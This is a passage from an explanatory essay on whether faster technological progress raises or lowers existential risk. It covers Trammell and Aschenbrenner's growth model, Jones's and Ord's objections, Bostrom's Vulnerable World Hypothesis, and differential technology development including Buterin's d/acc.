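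Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an additional dollar when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. The planner gives up consumption for safety until the benefit of 1% more consumption equals the harm from the additional risk. If γ > 1, the benefit of that 1% shrinks towards zero while the value of the future levels off, so the planner accepts less and less risk. The hazard rate then falls exponentially, and survival is possible. If γ = 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, which leaves cumulative risk infinite. If γ < 1, it settles at a constant level above zero.

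Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5 and cite several studies in support of a value above 1. One of these, a 2006 study by the economist Raj Chetty, is weaker support than it looks, because its average estimate was about 1. Chetty estimated γ from how people's working hours respond to their wages. In the model, a γ of 1 is the border between possible survival and certain catastrophe, but the border is this sharp only because the model runs forever. Over the next few centuries, a γ slightly below 1 and a γ slightly above it would give similar risks.

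### What the simulation shows

An illustrative simulation of the model starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, technology grows by 2% a year, and today's hazard rate is about 0.1% a year, in line with a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. Under the planner's policy, the chance of lasting survival from today is about 65%.

A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%, because it would skip the next ten years of risk. With a hazard rate that starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% a year, those years add about 0.011 to cumulative risk. Removing them multiplies the chance of survival by 1.011.

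By the same arithmetic, a short pause would add little risk, although a permanent halt would eventually be fatal in this model. If all technology stood still for five years, cumulative risk would rise by 0.005, and the chance of survival would fall by about a third of a percentage point. Cumulative risk from today onwards is about 0.43 in the simulation, so people would offset the added risk if they used the pause to remove a little over 1% of the later risk.

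The 65% is an illustration, not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values partly to make the graph clear, including those that make the hazard rate start to fall around 2049. In the long run the rate falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve, and most of the risk comes after the peak. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum thread about the first draft, one reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI mostly talk about the next 20 to 100. If the main danger comes within decades, getting richer at 2% a year will do little to reduce it in time.

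The planner in the basic simulation also sacrifices nothing for safety for another two decades or so, until the hazard rate peaks. This follows from the simple formula for the hazard rate. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner change the formula so that the first sacrifices are very effective, and the planner then starts making them early and gradually increases them.

### When safety runs on a fixed clock

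The results so far assume that faster progress also brings protection forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Suppose that safety policy improves with time, whatever happens to technology. Let technology grow as (1 + t)^k, and let policy multiply the danger by (1 + t)^(−2). The hazard rate is then

δ = (1 + t)^(k−2).

With slow progress (k = 0.5), cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. With faster progress (k = 1.5), the hazard rate still falls, but so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Stopping progress (k = 0) is the safest choice in this example. Cumulative risk is then 1 and the chance of survival is 37%, because protection keeps improving while the danger stays the same.

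Some protection does seem to work like this. Diplomats need time to negotiate a treaty and build the trust to keep it, and better computers may not speed them up much. Safety research can also continue while a dangerous technology is delayed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops stronger models on its usual schedule. In the example scenario, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is less productive than the central estimate. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the result only illustrates how valuable a delay could be if safety knowledge grows during it.

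The counterexample also limits the main result to balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate moves forward together. Pethokoukis uses the paper to argue that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, but speeding up AI alone is not a balanced acceleration. It could make us safer sooner if AI speeds up protective research as much as dangerous research, but the model does not settle whether it does.

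### When the danger comes from progress itself

All this concerns state risk. Transition risk comes from the steps themselves, so taking them quickly doesn't avoid it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model it with a hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time a given stretch of progress takes but multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ, so the total risk of that stretch is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

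| ζ | Risk of the same stretch at double speed | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls by half | All the danger is state risk |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | Doing more at once makes each step safer |
| 1 | Stays the same | Each step is equally dangerous at any speed |
| 1.5 | Rises by 41% | Haste makes each step more dangerous |
| 2 | Doubles | Each step is twice as dangerous at double speed |

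Nobody has measured ζ for any technology that could end civilisation. Values above 1 are plausible wherever people learn from one step before taking the next. A laboratory that runs two risky experiments at once cannot use an accident in one to make the other safer.

The economist Charles Jones has built models in which ζ is 1. In his "Russian roulette" model of 2016, each new idea carries a small chance of killing everyone. Producing ideas faster does not change the odds of surviving a given number of them. The important choice is when to stop, and if γ > 1, society should stop once it is rich enough. Suppose that γ is 2. If every doubling of technology carries a risk of about 7%, society should stop when consumption reaches 11 times the level at which life is barely worth living. If the risk per doubling is 0.7%, it should stop at 101 times that level.

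In a 2024 paper on AI, Jones applies the same reasoning to a technology that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% risk of extinction each year. If γ is 1, people should use it for forty years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a fifty-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, they should stop after between four and five years, by which point the cumulative risk is about 4%. A high γ therefore strengthens the case for growth in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and weakens it in Jones's. The models differ because people who gain little from further consumption can spend more on safety in the first, but can only avoid further risk in the second by stopping.

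Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about AI that could outperform people in all economically valuable work. In their model, faster growth raises the extinction hazard unless the AI also helps to reduce risk, and a planner who strongly dislikes risk almost never builds such AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* says that in a richer version of Jones's 2016 model, where inventors can choose to work on safety, growth isn't bad in itself but is worth less than safety, and the two compete for the same researchers.

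Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that with good policy, faster progress can lower the total risk even when ζ is above 1. When progress speeds up, the planner sees more danger and takes stronger precautions. Before any precautions have begun, acceleration lowers risk only if ζ is below 1. Once they are under way, the threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ. They warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that one precaution can cover any number of experiments. Some precautions do work this way, such as testing a city's wastewater for new viruses, but others, such as airtight doors, have to be installed in each laboratory.

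The real world has both state risk and transition risk, so the safest speed is a compromise. If transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, going faster eventually stops being safer, but the safest growth rate is still above zero whenever existing technology carries some state risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on a business site, quotes a passage on this tradeoff from the December 2025 revision.

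Suppose existing technology adds 0.1% risk per year at any speed of progress (state risk). Progress itself adds another 0.1% per year at today's speed (transition risk), and this annual risk rises with the square of the speed. Progress that takes ten years at today's speed then carries 1% state risk and 1% transition risk, or 2% in total. Doubling the speed changes these to 0.5% and 2%, while halving it changes them to 2% and 0.5%, so the total is 2.5% either way. Today's speed is the safest. If transition risk were four times as large, the total would be 5% at today's speed and 4% at half speed, so slowing down would be safer.

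The safest growth rate can therefore be positive but lower than today's. 2PM concludes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper that speed is the only thing that reduces exposure to danger, which doesn't follow. They do say in the revised abstract that the safest rate "may easily be high", but whether it is higher than today's depends on the sizes of the two risks, which nobody knows well.

### Can society always buy safety?

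Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of his later paper *High risk, low reward*. He objected that Aschenbrenner's first draft attributed the risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. For example, a society can consume less and still know how to make a deadly virus.

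Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism. In the new formula, the hazard rate rises with technology if people keep consuming the same share of what they could. But the formula still assumes that sacrificing enough consumption will always lower the hazard rate, however advanced technology becomes (the condition β > α). If this condition fails, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, and the speed of growth makes no difference. Aschenbrenner found a similar limit in the first draft. Catastrophe may be impossible to avert if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

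Thorstad therefore now doubts a different assumption, that money can always buy enough safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that rich societies have good reason to buy that safety if the assumption is true, but they don't show that it is true. A single invention with no affordable defence would make it false.

### Governments are not ideal planners

Governments may not spend money on safety even where doing so would reduce the risk. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. This would remove about a twentieth of the risk for less than a thousandth of the world's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use these figures to calculate that β is at least 87, whereas the simulation uses 2. If a β of 87 held for larger sums too,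 giving up 1% of consumption would more than halve the hazard rate, and an ideal planner would already be spending a great deal on safety.

Actual spending is tiny by comparison. Ord put it at about $100 million a year in 2020, counting only money meant specifically for reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. But Jones concludes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) that spending at least 1% of GDP a year (about $300 billion in the United States) on AI risk alone would be justified, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

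Shulman had already explained the gap in the forum discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The model treats the world as a single decision-maker, and such a world would have no nuclear arsenals. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear each other. Getting richer doesn't remove that fear, and it may give them more money for weapons.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result, but they argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Their January 2025 slides show that if the strictness of policy depends only on the level of technology, the model reduces to the simple version, in which faster progress is safer whenever survival is possible. This holds even if policy is always much too weak, so a government that spends a tenth of what it should, but spends more as technology advances, can still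 benefit from acceleration. Weak policy weakens their argument most when it also makes survival impossible or responds late.

Their model has no delay between a danger and the response, but one is easy to add. If governments always apply the policy that would have suited the technology of some years earlier, faster growth still shortens the time spent at each level of technology, but it also leaves policy further behind. With the simulation's long-run values, doubling growth from 2% to 4% a year lowers cumulative risk if the delay is under about 29 years and raises it if the delay is longer. If growth doubles from 10% to 20%, the break-even delay is only about six years.

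The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the discovery that CFCs threaten ozone, which is less than the longer figure, but the Clean Air Act came forty-seven years after leaded petrol first went on sale, which is more. Neither response would have been quick enough at the higher growth rates that people expect if AI transforms the economy.

### Does progress also bring the end closer?

Ord raises a different problem in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research institute Forethought. If all progress came one year earlier, people would enjoy every later improvement a year sooner. But humanity will end some day, and the gain depends on whether that end would also come a year earlier.

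If the date of humanity's end is fixed, for example because an asteroid will strike in a certain year, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the higher quality of the final years. If progress itself causes the end, for example through an invention that soon kills everyone, the end also comes a year earlier, so people lose a year and get nothing in return. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, because the best songs come sooner but the listener hears one fewer.

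Ord doesn't claim that faster progress is bad. He thinks both kinds of ending are plausible, and he suggests how advancing progress could still be worthwhile on average. If the final years will be ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance that the date is fixed would be enough.

His argument and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's differ on what happens to the risk from a year that faster progress skips. A society that jumps ahead by a year avoids that year's state risk, but if the danger is transition risk of the kind in Jones's models, it still takes the same dangerous steps, only sooner. Ord notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can represent either kind of risk or a mixture, and calls this approach promising.

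Trammell and Aschenbrenner also measure something different from Ord. They ask whether humanity survives indefinitely, so if catastrophe is certain, they count a temporary acceleration as harmless. Ord counts the years lost when catastrophe comes sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this loss can be large. If γ < 1, a society that stays at a low level of technology might face a hazard rate of 0.01% per year and last ten thousand years on average, while one that advances quickly to a rate of 1% would last a hundred. Neither survives for ever, but most people would prefer the first. Someone who doubts that the time of perils will ever end therefore has a reason to favour slower progress.

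### The argument depends on regulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies. They add that nothing in their paper supports opposing strict limits in general, as Andreessen's manifesto might be read to do. Readers who want fewer rules for AI have still taken the paper as support. Pethokoukis, for instance, remarks that rich countries sometimes invest too much in safety.

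In their model, a main benefit of growth is that it brings severe regulation sooner. In the simulation, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year in the long run, but the planner allows only 0.8% and gives up the rest for safety. As a result, the share of potential consumption that people enjoy halves about every 58 years. In some more general versions of the model, a planner who cares enough about the future restricts dangerous technology so tightly that consumption stops growing.

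## What if an invention has no technical defence?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a society willing to give up enough consumption can always make itself safe. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes how that assumption could fail. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Once a ball is drawn, people cannot put it back, because they cannot un-invent things.

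### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example changes one fact about physics. In 1933 Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which atomic bombs depend. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In the example, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

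Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret further. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason. After a few cities had been destroyed, it could confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is able to build a bomb, and the knowledge still threatens whoever rebuilds.

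Nuclear bombs are hard to build because fissile material is scarce. The world depends on that scarcity, which no policy created. The energy is easy to buy. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity with the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT costs about $50,000 wholesale.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

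- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
- **Limited global governance.** Countries have no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this last group the "apocalyptic residual".

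Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He set this threshold below existential catastrophe because people might accept drastic measures to prevent even a disaster that humanity would survive.

The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, or that every danger lacks a defence. A dangerous capability leaves the world vulnerable until people can afford protection against it, so the vulnerability is permanent only if no such protection is possible. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

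### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are a *Type-1* vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would probably devastate civilisation with it. A weapon can qualify by being so easy to make that hundreds of people each destroy a city, or by being extremely destructive. If a semi-skilled team of five could spend a year making a germ that would kill billions, one successful team would be enough to devastate civilisation.

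Faster progress could protect against some Type-1 dangers, for example through better vaccines and air filters against germs. Bostrom suspects that no technology may be able to protect against nuclear explosions. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) gives reasons to doubt technical defences against biological attacks too. Each kind of attack may need its own defence, so stopping one would leave people exposed to the others. Unless people are vaccinated beforehand, doctors must detect the germ, develop and test a remedy, and get it to perhaps billions of people before the disease takes hold. Some defences may also be impossible in principle. For example, all known living things adjust the activity of their genes to their surroundings, so nobody could switch that ability off to block an attack that exploited it.

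*Type-2a* vulnerabilities give powerful actors a strong incentive to cause mass destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, neither superpower could count on destroying all of the other's missile submarines, so an attacker had to expect retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and fear of being struck first could have been enough to start a war. Faster progress can cure this danger or cause it. Missile submarines were a new technology that made a first strike less attractive, while advances in sensors, drones and data processing could now make it more attractive again.

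In a *Type-2b* vulnerability, many people each do slight damage because they gain from it, and the combined damage is devastating. None of them has to be malicious or powerful. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming" in which the planet heats up by 15 or 20 °C instead of 3 °C. Technology has its best chance against this type, because people give up a harmful product when a harmless one is cheaper, and it does not matter if a few keep using the harmful one. But the substitute has to be at least nearly as cheap. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% of income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into the harmful choice.

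Finally, a *Type-0* vulnerability is a hidden risk that leads to devastation by accident, even though everyone involved cooperates and acts responsibly. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example, a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain an error. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Physicists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

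An experiment that could destroy the planet poses a pure transition risk, and no cure can follow such an accident. Better theory could reveal the danger beforehand, but doing the experiment sooner leaves less time to discover it.

### A million people with a small chance each

Type-1 dangers are hard to defend against because even a very small chance per person adds up. Suppose that a million people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. The probability that at least one of them does is

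1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%.

Almost all of these people are harmless, but together they make one attempt a year on average.

A defence that stops 99% of attempts would cut the yearly risk to about 1%. Over a century, however, that yearly risk adds up to about 63% again. Keeping the risk to 1% over the whole century would take a defence that stops 99.99% of attempts.

If a hundred million people have the capability, the 99% defence faces a hundred times as many attempts, and the yearly risk returns to 63%. If the number of capable people doubled every ten years, it would grow a hundredfold in about 66 years. For survival to last, the defence must improve faster than access spreads, by enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

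The result also depends on how the defence fails. The calculation assumes that each attempt has its own 1% chance of getting through, as it might if inspectors overlooked one parcel in a hundred. But a defence could instead have a 99% chance of stopping every attempt and a 1% chance of stopping none, as might be true of a drug that either works against a whole family of viruses or does not. The risk over a century would then be only about 1%.

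Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses the same kind of model for molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation. If N people each have a yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, the median time until the first one is about 0.7/(N × p) years. If each biologist's yearly chance is one in a million, the median is 231 years for 3,000 biologists and 23 years for 30,000. In his earlier paper, Sotos counted almost 180,000 people who had published at least five articles on genetic techniques in eight years. If all of them knew how to collapse civilisation, the median would be under four years, though he notes that far fewer people engineer organisms.

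Nobody has measured N or p for any such technology, and forecasts of the overall risk differ widely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives figures for the annual risk of extinction from engineered pathogens from the late 2030s onwards. Forecasts by specialists are consistent with about 0.02%, and forecasts by superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) with about 0.0002%. Both figures are far below the risks in the example, but extinction is much harder to cause than the devastation Bostrom defines.

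### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance.

He thinks halting technology is unrealistic because he counts ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so a halt would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. If it succeeded, humanity would stagnate permanently, which he considers an existential catastrophe. He does support slowing particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, while speeding up protective ones (selective acceleration). But if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances, this only buys time.

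Changing motives would help most when the risk depends on only a few actors. If two superpowers trusted each other, neither would be tempted to strike first, even if it could do so safely. For Type-1 dangers, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would require one attacker or thousands. In the million-person example, halving the number of attempts cuts the yearly risk from 63% to 39%, but catastrophe within a century remains almost certain.

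The remaining options are policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send police or a drone. He estimates the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would stop states from using a dangerous technology against each other, and would force reluctant states to police their own citizens. Bostrom thinks the two together would protect against most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue developing technology.

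Bostrom's remedy for dangerous technology is partly more technology, because it relies on mass surveillance. Surveillance has to pass the same tests as a vaccine or a missile shield, including being ready in time. Governments might have only hours or days to react once a blogger has explained how to turn a laboratory result into a weapon, so they would need to have built the system years before they knew which threat it had to stop.

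The other test is whether the remedy creates as much danger as it removes. Bostrom admits that even an unused surveillance system risks "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. He suggests systems that need several independent parties' permission to operate, but he doesn't know how reliable they would be. A permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, and a small yearly chance of one adds up too. At 0.5% a year, the risk over a century would be 39%.

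Bostrom does not claim that the benefits outweigh this danger. He calls the hypothesis one reason in favour of stronger policing and governance, and leaves most of the reasons against them to others.

### Is there any evidence of a black ball?

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum essay defending open technological progress, points out that statistics cannot settle whether the urn contains a black ball until someone draws one or the urn is empty. The astronomer Milan Ćirković also objects to Bostrom's claim that humanity has been lucky, writing in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science.

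Nielsen answers the charge of speculation by describing an imaginary planet. Its air is carbon dioxide, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a little oxygen and an intense spark could set whole plains of sand alight. The idea would seem absurd until somebody understood the chemistry, and then a fire would be trivial to start.

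This shows that a civilisation with a spotless record can still be vulnerable, but not that ours is. Mirror life (hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules) is one candidate on Earth, but nobody has made an invention that meets Bostrom's definition.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) suggests asking how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 no country could threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 the great powers plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nielsen argues that bioengineering is now making world-changing destruction possible for smaller groups at much lower cost. His question is easier to study because researchers can track what an attack would cost and how many people could carry it out.

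The forum essay offers another answer: a black ball need not be fatal if a different invention counteracts it. The essay assumes that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe, so every danger has an antidote somewhere in the urn. If more people drew at once, the antidote would be more likely to arrive before the danger or together with it. Faster drawing would shorten the wait if the antidote arrived later.

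That reasoning is sound if the antidotes exist, but some may not. The essay supports its assumption by estimating that at most about one in 500 million inventions is a black ball, which leaves many others that could serve as antidotes. But even a large number of inventions may include none that works against a particular danger. A million new drugs, for example, would not stop a nuclear explosion.

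An antidote also has to reach everyone. Nielsen observes that societies can often defend themselves only as fast as their institutions act, and institutions don't speed up just because laboratories do. Fire is his example of a danger that people have largely contained, through building codes, inspections, alarms and safer materials. The United States spent over $300 billion on fire safety in 2014.

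### Are strong states more dangerous than inventors?

The forum essay's strongest objection is that Bostrom's remedy relies on a powerful state, and states caused the events that have come closest to his threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world government with the powers Bostrom describes would have strong reasons to crush dissent. It might also hold back harmless inventions that could create rivals, and develop dangerous ones to stay ahead of its subjects. Bostrom mentions that it could keep a nuclear arsenal, and his surveillance system would give an AI access to almost everything people see and hear.

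This is good evidence that the remedy is dangerous, but weaker evidence that it is worse than the problem it is meant to solve. Throughout the history the essay cites, only states and armies could kill on such a scale, so we cannot infer from it what individuals would do with the same power. Some of the worst killing also happened in wars between states, which a world government might prevent.

The essay is more persuasive about incentives. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the solution to a safe first strike "trivial", since it could forbid such a strike. But governments often don't use the power they have to solve a problem. Many subsidise fossil fuels, for instance, when they could tax them. The essay accepts more modest international policing of nuclear weapons and other risky technologies, and Bostrom too would start with partial measures.

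### Looking into the urn

Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up too early on steering which technologies get invented. He proposes a map of possible technologies and how they depend on each other, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. Researchers could then look for catastrophic technologies, which Bostrom calls "black balls", before anybody invents them. Ćirković argues that the map could be useful without being complete, just as a mechanic can know which parts of a car tend to fail without knowing every part.

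However, a mechanic has seen thousands of broken cars, whereas nobody has seen the technologies of the next century. A good map would also be dangerous to publish, for the same reason that Szilard could not explain his secret. In the 1970s, the American weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a nuclear bomb, but refused to describe it. According to Nielsen, this was enough to inspire at least two people to work out plausible designs, which they lacked only the fissile material to build.

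Ćirković also proposes studying would-be destroyers and how they become so. He suspects that totalitarianism creates many of them, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. A novel is not evidence, but oppressive surveillance under Bostrom's plan could produce more of the people it is supposed to catch. If it doubled the number of attempts and stopped 90% of them, it would reduce the danger by 80% instead of 90%.

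Nielsen hopes for surveillance that reveals threats without giving the watchers power over everyone else. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, could screen orders for dangerous sequences while the orders remain encrypted. He says nobody yet knows how to do this for surveillance in general.

Limiting access may be the most practical option while a technology still requires special skills or equipment. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone instead of selling the machines that make it. In the earlier example, if only 10,000 people had the capability instead of a million, the yearly risk would be 1% with no defence. Adding the 99% effective defence would reduce it to 0.01%, or about 1% over a century.

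## Can protective technologies be sped up without speeding up dangerous ones?

Limiting who can use a dangerous technology works only while using it requires rare skills or equipment. Selective acceleration aims to have a defence ready before that period ends. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* identifies a very early attempt in China's Warring States period, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of aggression and taught threatened cities to withstand sieges. Their efforts reduced the toll of invasions until siege weapons improved, according to the introduction to a 2024 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*.

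### From Bostrom's proposal to a method for funders

Selective acceleration has an older name, differential technological development, which comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. In biology, he proposed promoting vaccines, drugs, protective equipment and sensors while holding back biological weapons. He thought developments that help attack and defence equally would generally be neutral for security.

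The proposal focuses on the order of inventions because Bostrom doubts that people can prevent them permanently. His "technology completion conjecture", which Sandberg discusses, is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless research more or less stops. Sandberg reviews past bans and finds none that was completely effective. They worked best when a technology needed large, visible facilities or when few people wanted it, and worst when it was cheap, popular and easy to hide, like recreational drugs. But the order of inventions can matter a great deal even if they all eventually arrive. Sandberg suggests that if vaccines had existed before Europeans began long sea voyages, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed in the Americas.

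Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a method for governments, companies and philanthropists. (The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), gives it a new name.) They recommend considering whether to delay technologies that increase a risk and favour three kinds that reduce it. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives examples of each in his own chapter:

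- *Safety technologies* change the risky technology itself. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at a coal power plant is one.
- *Defensive technologies* reduce the harm without changing the underlying technology. Sandberg puts seat belts and airbags here, though one could also call them changes to the car.
- *Substitute technologies* provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

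A funder using this method starts with one risk, because a technology can reduce one danger and increase another. For an engineered pandemic, Sandberg's examples suggest paying for better software to screen orders for synthetic DNA (a safety technology) and for vaccines against whole classes of pathogens (a defensive technology). The funder could also support wildlife vaccines that do not rely on a self-spreading virus (a substitute), and withhold money from experiments that make pathogens more transmissible.

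The funder must also judge whether money would change when each technology arrives. Sandberg thinks money helps most with neglected technologies that act directly on the problem and improve on something that already works. For example, early spending on solar power brought cheap panels forward. The price has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by 89%.

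Sandberg also points out that protective research needs only one willing funder. If ten funders decide independently, and each has a 20% chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The same arithmetic makes it likely that somebody will go ahead with a harmful project, as with the million potential attackers. Promoting a defence is therefore easier than enforcing restraint, provided the defence does not itself add to the danger.

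### Buterin's d/acc

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin calls his own version d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He describes it as a rebranding of differential technological development that gives more weight to liberal and democratic values.

His political argument is that free societies do better where defence is easy. Switzerland leaves much of its government to its cantons and to referendums, and he thinks it could do so partly because mountains protected it from invaders. He says the same of anarchist societies in Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, and contrasts both with the open Eurasian steppes. Technology could offer similar protection. Secure software would give governments less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and quick vaccines would give them less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

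A few favourable cases cannot show that easy defence produces freedom. Afghanistan is also mountainous but is not free, and medieval castles protected lords from the people they ruled. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin rejects the castle as a model and asks whether each technology concentrates power as well as whether it favours defence. Bostrom's surveillance tags might stop many attacks, but they would leave everyone dependent on whoever ran the system. Buterin argues that the people in control are often a source of danger themselves. His example is government funding for the kind of virus research that may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, whose origin is still disputed.

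He divides defence into four domains:

| Domain | Threats | Defences Buterin favours |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Local solar power and food production, satellite internet |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filtering, wastewater monitoring, fast vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks that nearly everyone recognises as attacks, such as hacking | Secure devices and operating systems, cryptography |
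| Information | Threats that people dispute, such as misinformation | Prediction markets, Community Notes |

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, shows corrections that users across the political spectrum have approved, so no official has to decide what is true. For physical defence, Buterin prefers resilience to weapons. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. He also warns in the interview that people who develop weapons for a war they support cannot know who will use them in the next one.

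Some funders have since backed protective technologies. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, pays for open-source work on vaccines, air quality and germ-killing light. In 2024 the start-up investor Entrepreneur First ran a programme for defensive technologies with $250,000 of investment.

### What d/acc cannot do about superintelligence

Buterin admitted in 2023 that his list of defences did not deal with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He did not trust a single world body to build it safely. In nine polls, he asked his Twitter followers whether they would rather see one organisation monopolise advanced AI or everyone wait ten years for it, and most chose the delay every time. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, replies that people who follow the founder of a cryptocurrency are bound to dislike central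 control.

Buterin also did not expect many competing AIs to keep each other in check, since the strongest could improve itself and pull ahead. He hoped instead to connect people more and more closely with computers, eventually through their brains, so that humans would be part of the superintelligence. This idea still needs research, and no one could use it as a defence soon.

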